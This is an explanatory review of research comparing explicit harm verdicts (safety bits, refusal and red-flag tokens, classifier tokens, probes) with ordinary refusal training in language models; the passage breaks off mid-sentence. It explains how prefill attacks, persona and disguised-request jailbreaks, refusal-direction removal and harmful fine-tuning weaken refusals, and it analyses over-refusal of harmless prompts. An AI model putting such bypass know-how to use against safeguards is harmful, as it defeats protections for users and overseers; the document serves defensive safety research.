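# Explicit harm judgments in language models, compared with refusal training

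## What does it mean to make a harm judgment explicit?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Companies that offer such models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. In refusal training, developers show the model example refusals or train it on people's preferences between responses. Most models learn the distinction between harmful and harmless this way, and it ends up spread across billions of numerical weights. Other designs make the model produce an explicit judgment, which is a verdict on harm that a person or a program can read separately from the answer. Proponents hope that an explicit judgment will help a model withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs made to get help that developers trained the model to refuse. They also hope it will show an overseer why the model refused.

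### One request, two models

"How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless programming question, since killing a process means stopping a running program. It is a good test because "kill" also appears in many harmful requests.

A language model splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network then computes a vector of numbers for every token, called its hidden state, which also depends on the tokens before it. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it and repeats. If x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response, the model's only output is π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the probability of each token given everything before it.

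Refusal training changes the probabilities a model assigns to responses. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect written responses to many requests and adjust the weights to minimise the summed negative log-probability of the response tokens, which makes those responses more probable. Refusals are trained in the same way as any other response. Preference training starts from comparisons between responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's preferences, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. None of these objectives contains a term for whether the request is harmful.

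A refusal-trained model goes straight from the Python question to the first token of its response. An answer probably follows if the response opens with "To" or "You", and a refusal if it opens with "I cannot". The response doesn't show whether the model took account of the word "process" or reacted to "kill". The probability of refusal words is only partly useful as a substitute for an explicit verdict. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested this on six models and found that its usefulness varied considerably, with notably poor results on Mistral and Qwen2-7B.

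In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) built a model that classifies a request as safe or unsafe before responding. They inserted a binary variable, called the safety bit, halfway through the layers of a small Llama model. A classifier computes a number from the hidden states of the lower layers, and the bit is 1 if that number is above zero and 0 otherwise. The upper layers have learned to answer when the bit is 1 and to refuse when it is 0. This model also refused the Python question, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the word "kill". So an explicit judgment can be just as wrong as an implicit one, but an operator can see that the bit is 0 and set it to 1 by hand.

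### The argument from dilution

Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that leaving the harm judgment implicit makes a model less safe. They reason that a model able to fulfil a harmful request already has the knowledge to do so, so safety training mainly teaches a binary classification between requests to fulfil and requests to refuse. Refusal training doesn't teach this classification directly. The model has to pick it up while learning to produce good responses, and the same training also teaches tone, style and phrasing. Li and Kim argue that these other aims dilute the harm signal. The model can still refuse a plainly harmful request, but it has no firm boundary to apply when an attacker disguises the request.

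As evidence, the researchers measured hesitation in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over the first 100 tokens of a response, they computed the entropy of the 100 most likely candidate tokens, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly among them. Entropy was lowest for direct harmful requests, higher when the researchers wrote the start of the model's response for it to continue (a prefill), and highest when they nested the request inside an elaborate scenario.

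This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. The entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, not about harm, and an elaborate scenario can probably be continued in more ways than a blunt question, regardless of content. There is also some tension within the theory, because Li and Kim observe in an appendix that refusals follow a few standard formulas, so safety training involves much less variation in tone and phrasing than other training. The dilution would then have to come mostly from training on ordinary helpful answers, which the entropy measurement cannot show. Their proposed remedy, a classifier token with its own training target, is a more direct test of the idea.

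In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety-trained models differ from their base models mostly in the first few response tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful output 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Since a refusal opening alone prevented most of the harmful output, training can make a model look safe while changing little beyond the first few tokens.

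Qi and colleagues also explain why neither form of refusal training closes this shortcut. Human writers do not normally write examples that begin a harmful answer and then break off. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has nothing to penalise. As a result, when a response already began with harmful text, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose from almost zero to more than 50%.

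Later refusal training has done better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the response. Li and Kim doubt that more varied training data can fix the underlying problem, particularly where harmful content appears several times in the middle of a response. Even so, an explicit design that beats the Llama 2 models of 2023 does not necessarily beat the best refusal training.

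### Where the verdict sits, and what it controls

Some designs put the verdict in a token. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) adds a marker to the start of every training response, one for refusals and another for answers, so the trained model emits its verdict before anything else. Li and Kim instead add a classifier token to the input, and a small output layer labels that token's hidden state benign or malicious.

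Other designs, such as the safety bit and the earlier system SafeSwitch, compute the verdict as a number inside the network. SafeSwitch uses a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states) to detect harmful intent, and redirects generation when it is detected. Ordinary models already seem to contain usable signals of this kind. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found them in the hidden states of the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn.

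A model can also state its verdict in written reasoning. Models such as OpenAI's o3 write a reasoning trace before the final answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), prints a trace in which o3 classes a request as disallowed under the policy on weapons and concludes that it must refuse. The paper calls o3 refusal-trained because it was still trained to either comply fully or refuse. The model nevertheless belongs with the explicit designs, since its verdict appears in readable text before the answer.

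The o3 example also shows a weakness in judging requests. When the researchers asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic in more neutral wording, o3 answered in full. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the judgment on the response rather than on the user's apparent intent. Training scores each response for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product h × s, so an unsafe response with s = 0 earns no reward however helpful it is.

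Being able to read a verdict is one thing, and having it control the answer is another. A classifier that merely writes its output to a log is perfectly readable and changes nothing. Li and Kim describe three degrees of control for their own token:

- In the loosest arrangement, the response tokens can draw on the classifier token's hidden state, which may or may not alter what follows.
- In the strictest, the system halts as soon as the classifier outputs "malicious" and prints a fixed refusal, so that every false alarm becomes a false refusal.
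- Their own choice lies between these. The system inserts the opening words of a refusal and lets the model continue with an explanation.

A marker at the start of a response controls the output less strictly than a forced halt does. *Refusal Tokens* notes that a refusal is likely but not guaranteed after the refusal marker.

The safety bit can force the model to refuse but not to comply. With the bit fixed at 0, Feng and colleagues' model refused every prompt in their test. With the bit fixed at 1, it still refused 39.0% of the harmful prompts, close to the 42.0% that the unmodified model refused. The original refusal training is still in the weights, so the model falls back on its implicit judgment when the bit is 1. It is harder to show that written reasoning controls the answer. If a trace ends in "we must refuse" and the model then refuses, that does not prove the trace caused the refusal.

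### Two rates and a threshold

Comparing these designs with refusal training takes at least two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests or attacks that the model complies with, although Qi and colleagues use the term only for attacks and call the figure without an attack the harmfulness rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Both are needed because a model can get an ASR of zero by refusing everything, or an over-refusal rate of zero by answering everything.

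*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, including words with a second meaning, figures of speech, violent verbs with harmless targets, and questions about video games or historical events. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, which the researchers made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, they changed "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A rule based only on the word "kill" would get one of these two prompts wrong. The researchers classified the responses by hand and counted partial refusals separately, such as a response that first objects to killing and then suggests ways to kill time at an airport. Some of the models ran with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request.

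| Model | Safe prompts: full / partial refusal (%) | Unsafe prompts: full / partial refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38 / 21.6 | 99.5 / 0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14 / 15.6 | 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 / 0.8 | 23.5 / 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 / 9.2 | 87.5 / 9 |
| GPT-4, standard system prompt | 6.4 / 2 | 97.5 / 2 |

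Llama 2 and GPT-4 look about the same on the unsafe prompts but differ on the safe ones. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the weaker models rely too heavily on certain words. They acknowledge that the prompts are short English questions with no surrounding conversation, and that a good score does not establish a general strength, although failure does reveal a definite weakness. The unsafe prompts are plain requests, so performance on them is weak evidence of how models handle jailbreaks.

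Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032), so one rate cannot be used to estimate the other. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of benign prompts and gave harmful output on 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of benign prompts and gave harmful output on 0.16% of toxic ones.

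Within a single model the two rates do pull against each other, because both depend on the operating point. This is the threshold at which suspicion turns into refusal, and it fixes how many harmful requests the model catches and how many harmless ones it refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrow two formulas from signal detection theory to keep the threshold apart from the ability to tell harmful from harmless. Let H be the share of unsafe requests refused and F the share of safe requests refused, and let z convert a rate into its position on a normal curve, in standard deviations. Then

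d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means better separation, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse.

Two published XSTest results show why this is useful. With its safety bit set automatically, Safe Transformer refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32.8% of the safe ones. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a fixed refusal refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones. Although Safe Transformer refused far more of the unsafe prompts, d′ is about 2.0 for both models, which means they separate safe from unsafe prompts about equally well. They differ mainly in their thresholds, with c roughly −1.4 for the safety bit and +0.3 for the refusal-trained model. These results illustrate the distinction but don't rank the methods, because the experiments used different training data and one more refusal among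 the 200 unsafe prompts would raise Safe Transformer's d′ to about 2.4.

A design that outputs a score lets its operator choose the threshold directly. Operators of a refusal-trained model have less precise control, mainly through the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested eight families of system prompt on 13 models, though with only about 30 requests for each of the three proprietary models. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, but its ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests (d′) changed much less, and not consistently. A fall in attack success rate (ASR) after a new safety measure may also reflect only a shift in the refusal threshold (c).

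Refusal rates can also mislead about the newest models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models identical biology prompts and recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing between the prompts' risk levels, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities or rely on measurements of doubtful validity. The most trustworthy comparisons between explicit judgment and refusal training are therefore those made within a single experiment, with the same requests, attacks and grader for both models.

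## Where is the harm judgment in a model trained only to refuse?

A refusal-trained model outputs only token probabilities, but it must somehow distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers have looked for this distinction in the model's hidden states and usually find a readable signal, often well before the last layer. It is harder to show that the signal represents harm, or that the model uses it when it refuses.

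### Training and testing a probe

To probe a model, a researcher collects requests with known labels, harmful or harmless. The model processes each one, and the researcher records a hidden state h, usually that of the last token. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The researcher then tests the probe on requests left out of the training. Since a linear probe can do no more than add up weighted numbers, high accuracy suggests that the model has already separated the two classes.

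*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed that this inference can fail, using probes on seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests, but their accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on familiar data, but only 29.0% on HarmBench and 41.7% on AdvBench. Both test sets contain only harmful requests, so the probe classified most of them as harmless.

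Further experiments suggest that the probes had learned the wording and form of harmful requests. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without a language model, was usually more than 95% accurate on familiar data. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of these requests harmful, and their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to at least 82.7%. On the safe prompts of XSTest, which include the question about killing a Python process, the probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80%.

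These probes had evidently learned how the datasets differed in wording. That is a fault in the probes' training, not evidence that the models lack a representation of harm. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report by Maruyama and Pace, helps to distinguish sensitivity to wording from a representation of harm. They tested simple linear classifiers on 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of its training to the finished model. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was about 0.9 even when the network's weights were close to random, so the classifiers could tell the requests apart by their words alone. After a language model reworded the test requests, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the early versions but stayed high for the finished model. Training had apparently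 added something that did not depend on particular words.

### Predicting the model's own refusals

In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal instead. They hypothesise that safety training embeds a classifier in the model that decides whether to refuse or comply. To approximate it, they built a "surrogate classifier" by adding a linear output layer to the first few layers of a model and training that output layer to predict whether the full model would refuse.

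The researchers built surrogates for five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5, Gemma, Gemma 2 and Granite families. They used two datasets: AdvBench's 520 harmful requests paired with 520 harmless counterparts, and a sample of 1,000 requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. They measured agreement by F1, which balances the share of predicted refusals that were real against the share of real refusals that the surrogate predicted. For all five models, the best surrogate scored above 0.8 using the first 20% of the layers. Surrogates needed more layers when the test data differed from the training data. For the first Gemma model, a surrogate trained on AdvBench reached 0.9 with about 20% of the layers when tested on AdvBench, but needed about 50% when tested on OR-Bench.

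A surrogate also has to reproduce the model's mistakes. Llama 2 refused 208 of the 500 harmless OR-Bench requests and answered only one of the 500 harmful ones. Still, refusal and harm mostly coincide in such data. On AdvBench, the first Gemma model's refusals differed from the harm labels in only 31 of 1,040 cases, so a surrogate could score well by detecting either. The results show that refusals can be predicted early in the network, but not what the early layers represent.

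### Pretraining or safety training?

If refusal training creates the signal, it should be weak or missing in models tuned without safety limits. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) looked for it in four versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the standard instruction-tuned model, one with extra safety training, an "uncensored" one tuned for helpfulness without safety limits, and a "dark" one tuned for malicious use. Even the uncensored version refused or gave only slight help in more than 45% of its responses to harmful requests.

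The researchers used the AEGIS-2 safety dataset to train linear probes at 15 positions in every layer of the uncensored model. At most positions, the probes matched or beat guard models, which are separate models trained to classify harmful text. The guard models scored below 82% on this dataset. Certain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, gave the strongest signals, but the average head did worse than any other position.

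Song and colleagues also tracked the signal across tokens. While the model was processing a malicious request, probes on different heads gave conflicting outputs. These outputs converged at the last tokens of the chat template, the fixed text that closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's. They did not converge to a comparable degree for benign requests.

AISA, the detector built on these findings, averages the scores of the 16 best heads. With Llama-3.1-8B, its mean accuracy over 13 datasets was 91.9%, against 92.0% for GPT-5-mini. It was also 92.9% accurate on XSTest, where the probes of Wang and colleagues did badly. Much of this improvement seems to come from the training data, which included harmless requests that look harmful. Song and colleagues attribute half the improvement to the data. AISA was not trained on AEGIS-2, so that dataset tests how well the detector transfers,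 and its accuracy there was only 72.2%. The probes that beat the guard models had the advantage of being trained on AEGIS-2.

The probes' weights were also more similar across the four versions than chance would explain. Song and colleagues conclude that the model acquires "safety awareness" in pretraining, before anyone trains it to refuse. This is plausible, since a model that predicts text well has to represent what the text is about. But all four versions had some tuning after pretraining, so the experiment can't isolate what pretraining contributed.

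LADE, the method proposed in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, points to later training instead. It ignores hidden states and looks at the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible first token of its response. For each token v, the researchers compute

Δ(v) = |μ_h(v) − μ_b(v)|,

where μ_h(v) is the token's average probability after harmful requests and μ_b(v) its average after benign ones. LADE keeps the 500 tokens with the largest gaps. It then blocks a new request if the probabilities of these tokens are close enough to those for known harmful requests.

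Many of the 500 tokens are not refusal words. Including them improved detection on all six models tested, with the largest gains on those where refusal words alone worked worst. A list drawn from one model also worked on the others, with an average accuracy of 96.6% over all 36 pairings of source and target. Accuracy fell from 96.6% using the first token's probabilities to 92.2% using the second's and 84.5% using the third's, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens.

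To find where the signal comes from, the researchers compared the base Gemma-7B model with its instruction-tuned version. LADE's accuracy was 68.4% on the base model, where it missed every AdvBench request, and 94.0% on the instruction-tuned one. They attribute the difference to safety alignment. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer in a chat format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety alignment.

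AISA and LADE need not contradict each other, because they measure different signals. Pretraining may produce hidden states that separate harmful from harmless text, and later training may connect that difference to the first word of the response. Neither paper measured both signals in the same model, so this explanation is a conjecture.

### Intervening on the signal

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the response. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change it and see whether the response changes.

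Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests).

The vector r became known as the refusal direction. Removing the component along r from the hidden states made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These effects show that the models used the signal when producing refusals.

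Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cones of such directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. Two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any one of them still had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests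 in the categories unrelated to safety.

The harmful-minus-harmless direction partly encodes style. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) added this direction to Gemma-2-9B as it responded to questions about its own instructions, which it already refused to answer. The model still refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. The test used only ten prompts, but adding a random direction of the same size had no such effect.

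The way Arditi and colleagues obtained r also leaves its meaning ambiguous. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so r, the difference between the two averages, could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. Telling these apart requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

### Recognising harm without refusing

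Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared four groups of requests: harmful ones the model refused, harmful ones it answered, harmless ones it answered and harmless ones it refused. They recorded hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows it.

At the end of the instruction, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the refused harmful requests than to the harmless ones. At the end of the template, the hidden states grouped by whether the model refused, so those same requests lay closer to the harmless requests that the model answered. Between these two points, the model had apparently moved from representing the request to preparing its response.

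Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction by subtracting average activations at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so to test whether the two have different roles, the researchers designed a task in which they would produce opposite answers. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

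This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request. The result for the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a typical word of refusal. In an online discussion of the work, a reader similarly objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. If so, the experiment separates assessing harm from producing refusal words, but leaves open whether the model represents a decision to refuse, as distinct from those words.

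The separation helps explain some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal almost unchanged.

But some jailbreaks do suppress the harmfulness signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three classes of successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed refusal and left harmfulness intact. Prompts that reworded the request suppressed harmfulness while the refusal signal stayed active. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. The harmfulness signal then reappeared once the model was already writing a compliant response, strongly for the first two classes and more weakly for the third.

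### Exposing the judgment or binding it to the answer

Given these findings, an explicit design may not need to create a harm judgment, because a refusal-trained model often already has something like one. The design can expose the existing judgment, make the answer depend on it, or do both.

Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that reads a model's harm judgment from its hidden states without retraining the model. It checks whether a request's hidden state is closer to those of harmful requests or harmless ones. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. Those prompts had succeeded even though their hidden states in Qwen2 were mostly closer to the harmful group.

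AISA also uses the judgment to control the answer. Below a score of 0.4 the model generates normally, between 0.4 and 0.85 the system shifts its token probabilities towards a refusal, and from 0.85 it forces one. Song and colleagues graded the dark model's responses to HarmBench from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful help, and AISA lowered the average from 2.43 to 1.05. On the uncensored model, lowering the first threshold from 0.4 to 0.15 raised the number of false refusals on XSTest from 6 to 31. LADE's filter also increased false refusals on some models. With Mistral-7B, it cut the number of harmful AdvBench requests the model complied with from 289 to 42 out of 520, but raised the number of ordinary instructions it refused from 10 to 82 out of 500.

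HARC, the training method of Chua and colleagues, builds the binding into the weights. Let p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the model's hidden states align with the harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful request, training minimises

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

which is zero only when both alignments reach a chosen level m. For a harmless request, training penalises any positive alignment. A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the response, to catch harm that the model represents only once it has started writing. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and over-refusal was lower than in the original models. Training also included ordinary written refusals, so a comparison with the original models can't show how much of the gain came from the coupling.

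HARC is a useful intermediate case because it gives the harm judgment its own training target without making the model print a verdict. It is also relevant to the dilution argument of Li and Kim, who hold that refusal training leaves the harm signal too weak. For persona prompts, the signal is strong enough but too weakly connected to the answer. When a request is disguised, however, the signal can be missing as the model starts to respond, so tying the answer more closely to a judgment of the request would not stop those attacks. Stopping them would require improving the judgment or repeating it during the response.

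## How can a special token carry the judgment?

A model's vocabulary can include special tokens, which have no meaning in ordinary text. Chat models use some of them to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A special token can also carry a verdict on harm. In some designs the model writes the token, and the token's probability serves as the verdict. In others the system inserts the token and reads the verdict from the model's hidden state at that token.

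### A label before the response

The idea goes back to *Refusal Tokens* (December 2024), which builds on control codes, the labels that earlier researchers placed in front of a text to set its style or content. *Refusal Tokens* puts a "refuse" token in front of every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token in front of every other response, then fine-tunes the model as usual, with no extra term in the objective. The model learns to predict the label along with the rest of the response. Because each token depends on those before it, the label makes the matching kind of response more likely.

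The probability of the refuse token is available before the model starts its answer. A refusal-trained model has no single equivalent number, because it can begin a refusal in several ways. Ordinary refusal words are a poor substitute on some models. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B caught harmful requests about as often as Qwen3-8B did, but wrongly flagged many more harmless ones. On Qwen3-8B, one refusal word dominated the others for 98.6% of harmful requests, compared with 61.3% on Qwen2-7B. Training with a refusal token should avoid this problem, because every refusal then begins with the same token.

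The main experiments in *Refusal Tokens* trained Llama 3 8B on general conversations mixed with about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples from the CoCoNot dataset. A contrast example is a request that the model should answer even though it resembles one it should refuse. Safety is only one of the five reasons for refusing that CoCoNot covers. The others are that a request is incomplete, has no determinate answer, exceeds the model's abilities, or treats the model as a person with feelings and opinions.

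A single refuse token shows that the model is about to refuse, but not that it has found the request harmful. The researchers also trained a version with a separate token for each of the five categories, and only its safety token comes close to a verdict on harm.

### Setting the refusal rate with a threshold

With a refusal token, the operator can choose the first token by a rule instead of letting the model sample it. The system emits the refuse token for a request x if

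P(refuse | x) > T,

where T is a threshold between 0 and 1, and otherwise emits the respond token. A lower T means more refusals.

The paper illustrates this with a mistaken question, "When did George Orwell write 'The Invisible Man'?" If the model gives the refuse token a probability of 0.3, the system emits that token at T = 0.1, and the model points out that H. G. Wells wrote the novel, which was published in 1897. At T = 0.5, the system emits the respond token instead, and the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952. The weights are the same in both cases. Without the token, a developer who wanted a different refusal rate would have to retrain the model on data with a different share of refusals.

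A threshold applies to every request, including those the model should answer. With T = 0.1 for the single refuse token, the model refused all the unsafe requests in the CoCoNot test, but it also refused more contrast requests (22.8%, up from 13.3%). Category tokens allow a more selective adjustment. When the researchers set T = 0.1 only for the two categories that the model refused least reliably, refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while refusals of contrast requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. They chose these thresholds on the same test requests, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

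The categories also overlap. A model could refuse a request for personal stock advice, for example, because it lacks current data, can't see the user's portfolio or shouldn't give financial advice. Suppressing the token for requests that treat the model as a person had little effect, because the model often refused those requests under another category's token. Training with category tokens may still make the categories more distinct inside the network. Khindkar and Povarova cite work from 2026 that obtained separable refusal directions after such training and used them to control several categories. By contrast, Joad and colleagues found that adding any category's direction had much the same effect in the ordinary models they studied.

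Results on XSTest suggest that the token's threshold mostly changes how readily the model refuses, and has less effect on how well it separates safe from unsafe prompts. With the single refusal token in normal use, the model fully refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts and 16.4% of the safe ones. When the researchers forced the respond token every time, these figures fell to 63.5% and 5.6%. In signal detection terms, c, which is higher when the model refuses less readily, rose from about −0.2 to +0.6, while d′, which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of prompt, fell only from about 2.3 to 1.9.

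Training with the token improved the separation somewhat, even without a threshold. On CoCoNot, the F1 score rose from 0.918 to 0.940 and refusals of contrast requests fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. The benefit depended on the model and the training data. For Mistral, F1 rose only from 0.936 to 0.939, and refusals of contrast requests increased. Without contrast examples in training, Llama 3 refused about a third of the contrast requests whether or not it had the token.

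A second experiment showed the value of contrast examples more clearly. The researchers trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. When trained on 2,000 such refusals without contrast examples, the model also refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of contrast examples, which were answerable questions about dated events, prevented this.

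### When the label and the response disagree

In the CoCoNot test, the model emitted the refuse token 1,048 times and went on to answer in 29 of those cases, according to a Llama 3.1 70B judge. It emitted the respond token 323 times and refused anyway in 46 cases, or 14%.

Many of the 29 answers were to requests that treated the model as a person. When asked for its opinion on climate change, the model emitted the refusal token for that category, wrote that it had no personal opinions, and then summarised the scientific evidence. The judge counted this as an answer, although it is arguably the right response for that label. Refusals after the respond token are harder to dismiss. They fit the XSTest result, where the model still refused most unsafe prompts when the respond token was forced. The label evidently doesn't replace the tendency to refuse that the model learned from the rest of its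 training.

The probability is also an inexact measure of confidence. On average, the model's predicted refusal rate differed from its actual rate by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a standard correction reduced the gap only to 0.23. An operator therefore has to find a suitable threshold by testing. Training with the token did make behaviour more consistent. Over five attempts at each request, the model gave the same kind of response every time for 87% of requests, compared with 81% for a model trained without the token.

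None of this establishes resistance to jailbreaks, because the paper assumes that users are not trying to defeat the system and its tests include no jailbreaks. According to its ethics statement, users must not be able to insert the respond token themselves. Because the model emits its label before the response, the label can't reflect harm that becomes apparent only later.

### Flagging harm during the response

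*A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) uses a token that marks harmful content instead of a refusal and can appear anywhere in a response. If the model gives this token a noticeable probability while writing something harmful, the provider's system can withhold the text, so the model doesn't have to refuse.

Training takes a harmful response, picks a random position in it and minimises a sum of three terms:

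L = α₁ · L_flag + α₂ · D_after + α₃ · D_benign.

L_flag falls as the model gives the red flag token more probability at the positions up to the chosen one. D_after measures how far the model's predictions after the token depart from those of the original model, and D_benign does the same for responses to harmless requests. The weights α₁ to α₃ set how much each term counts. The only intended change to a harmful response is the added token, whereas ordinary refusal training has to replace the whole response with a refusal.

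The researchers trained three models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. They flagged a response when the token's probability passed a threshold, set at 0.1% for two of the models and 1% for the third. Nearly all prefill attacks and repeated sampling attempts ended in a refusal or a flag. Detection did not weaken in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, even though the models had been trained only on single exchanges.

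Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version with the red flag token fixed at the start of the response. It resisted prefills and repeated sampling as well as the flexible version did, so stopping those attacks did not depend on the flexible position. The flexible position did help against attackers who could fine-tune the model. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on about 100 harmful examples and then reapplied the weight changes that had taught it the token, the flexible version separated harmful from harmless responses much better than the fixed one. But a flag protects only a system whose operator filters the output, because anyone running the model on their own computer can ignore it.

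### A token that only classifies

Li and Kim's classifier token, presented at the 2025 ICML conference, separates the verdict from the writing more fully. The system places the token at the start of the input, so the model never writes it. A small output layer then turns the token's hidden state into p, the probability that the content is benign. Li and Kim use a separate token because training the same hidden state to both predict the next word and classify harm could make it worse at both tasks.

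The training loss adds the two tasks together:

L = L_text + λ · L_cls,  with  L_cls = −[b · log p + (1 − b) · log(1 − p)].

L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, and b is 1 for benign content and 0 for malicious content. The label b gives harm its own training target, which is meant to solve the dilution problem. The weight λ is small, 0.01 in the first stage of training and at most 0.1 in the second, so that classification doesn't interfere with learning to predict text.

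The token's position creates a difficulty. Attention normally lets a token draw information only from earlier tokens, so a token at the very start would have nothing to draw on. Li and Kim therefore change the attention rules for this token alone:

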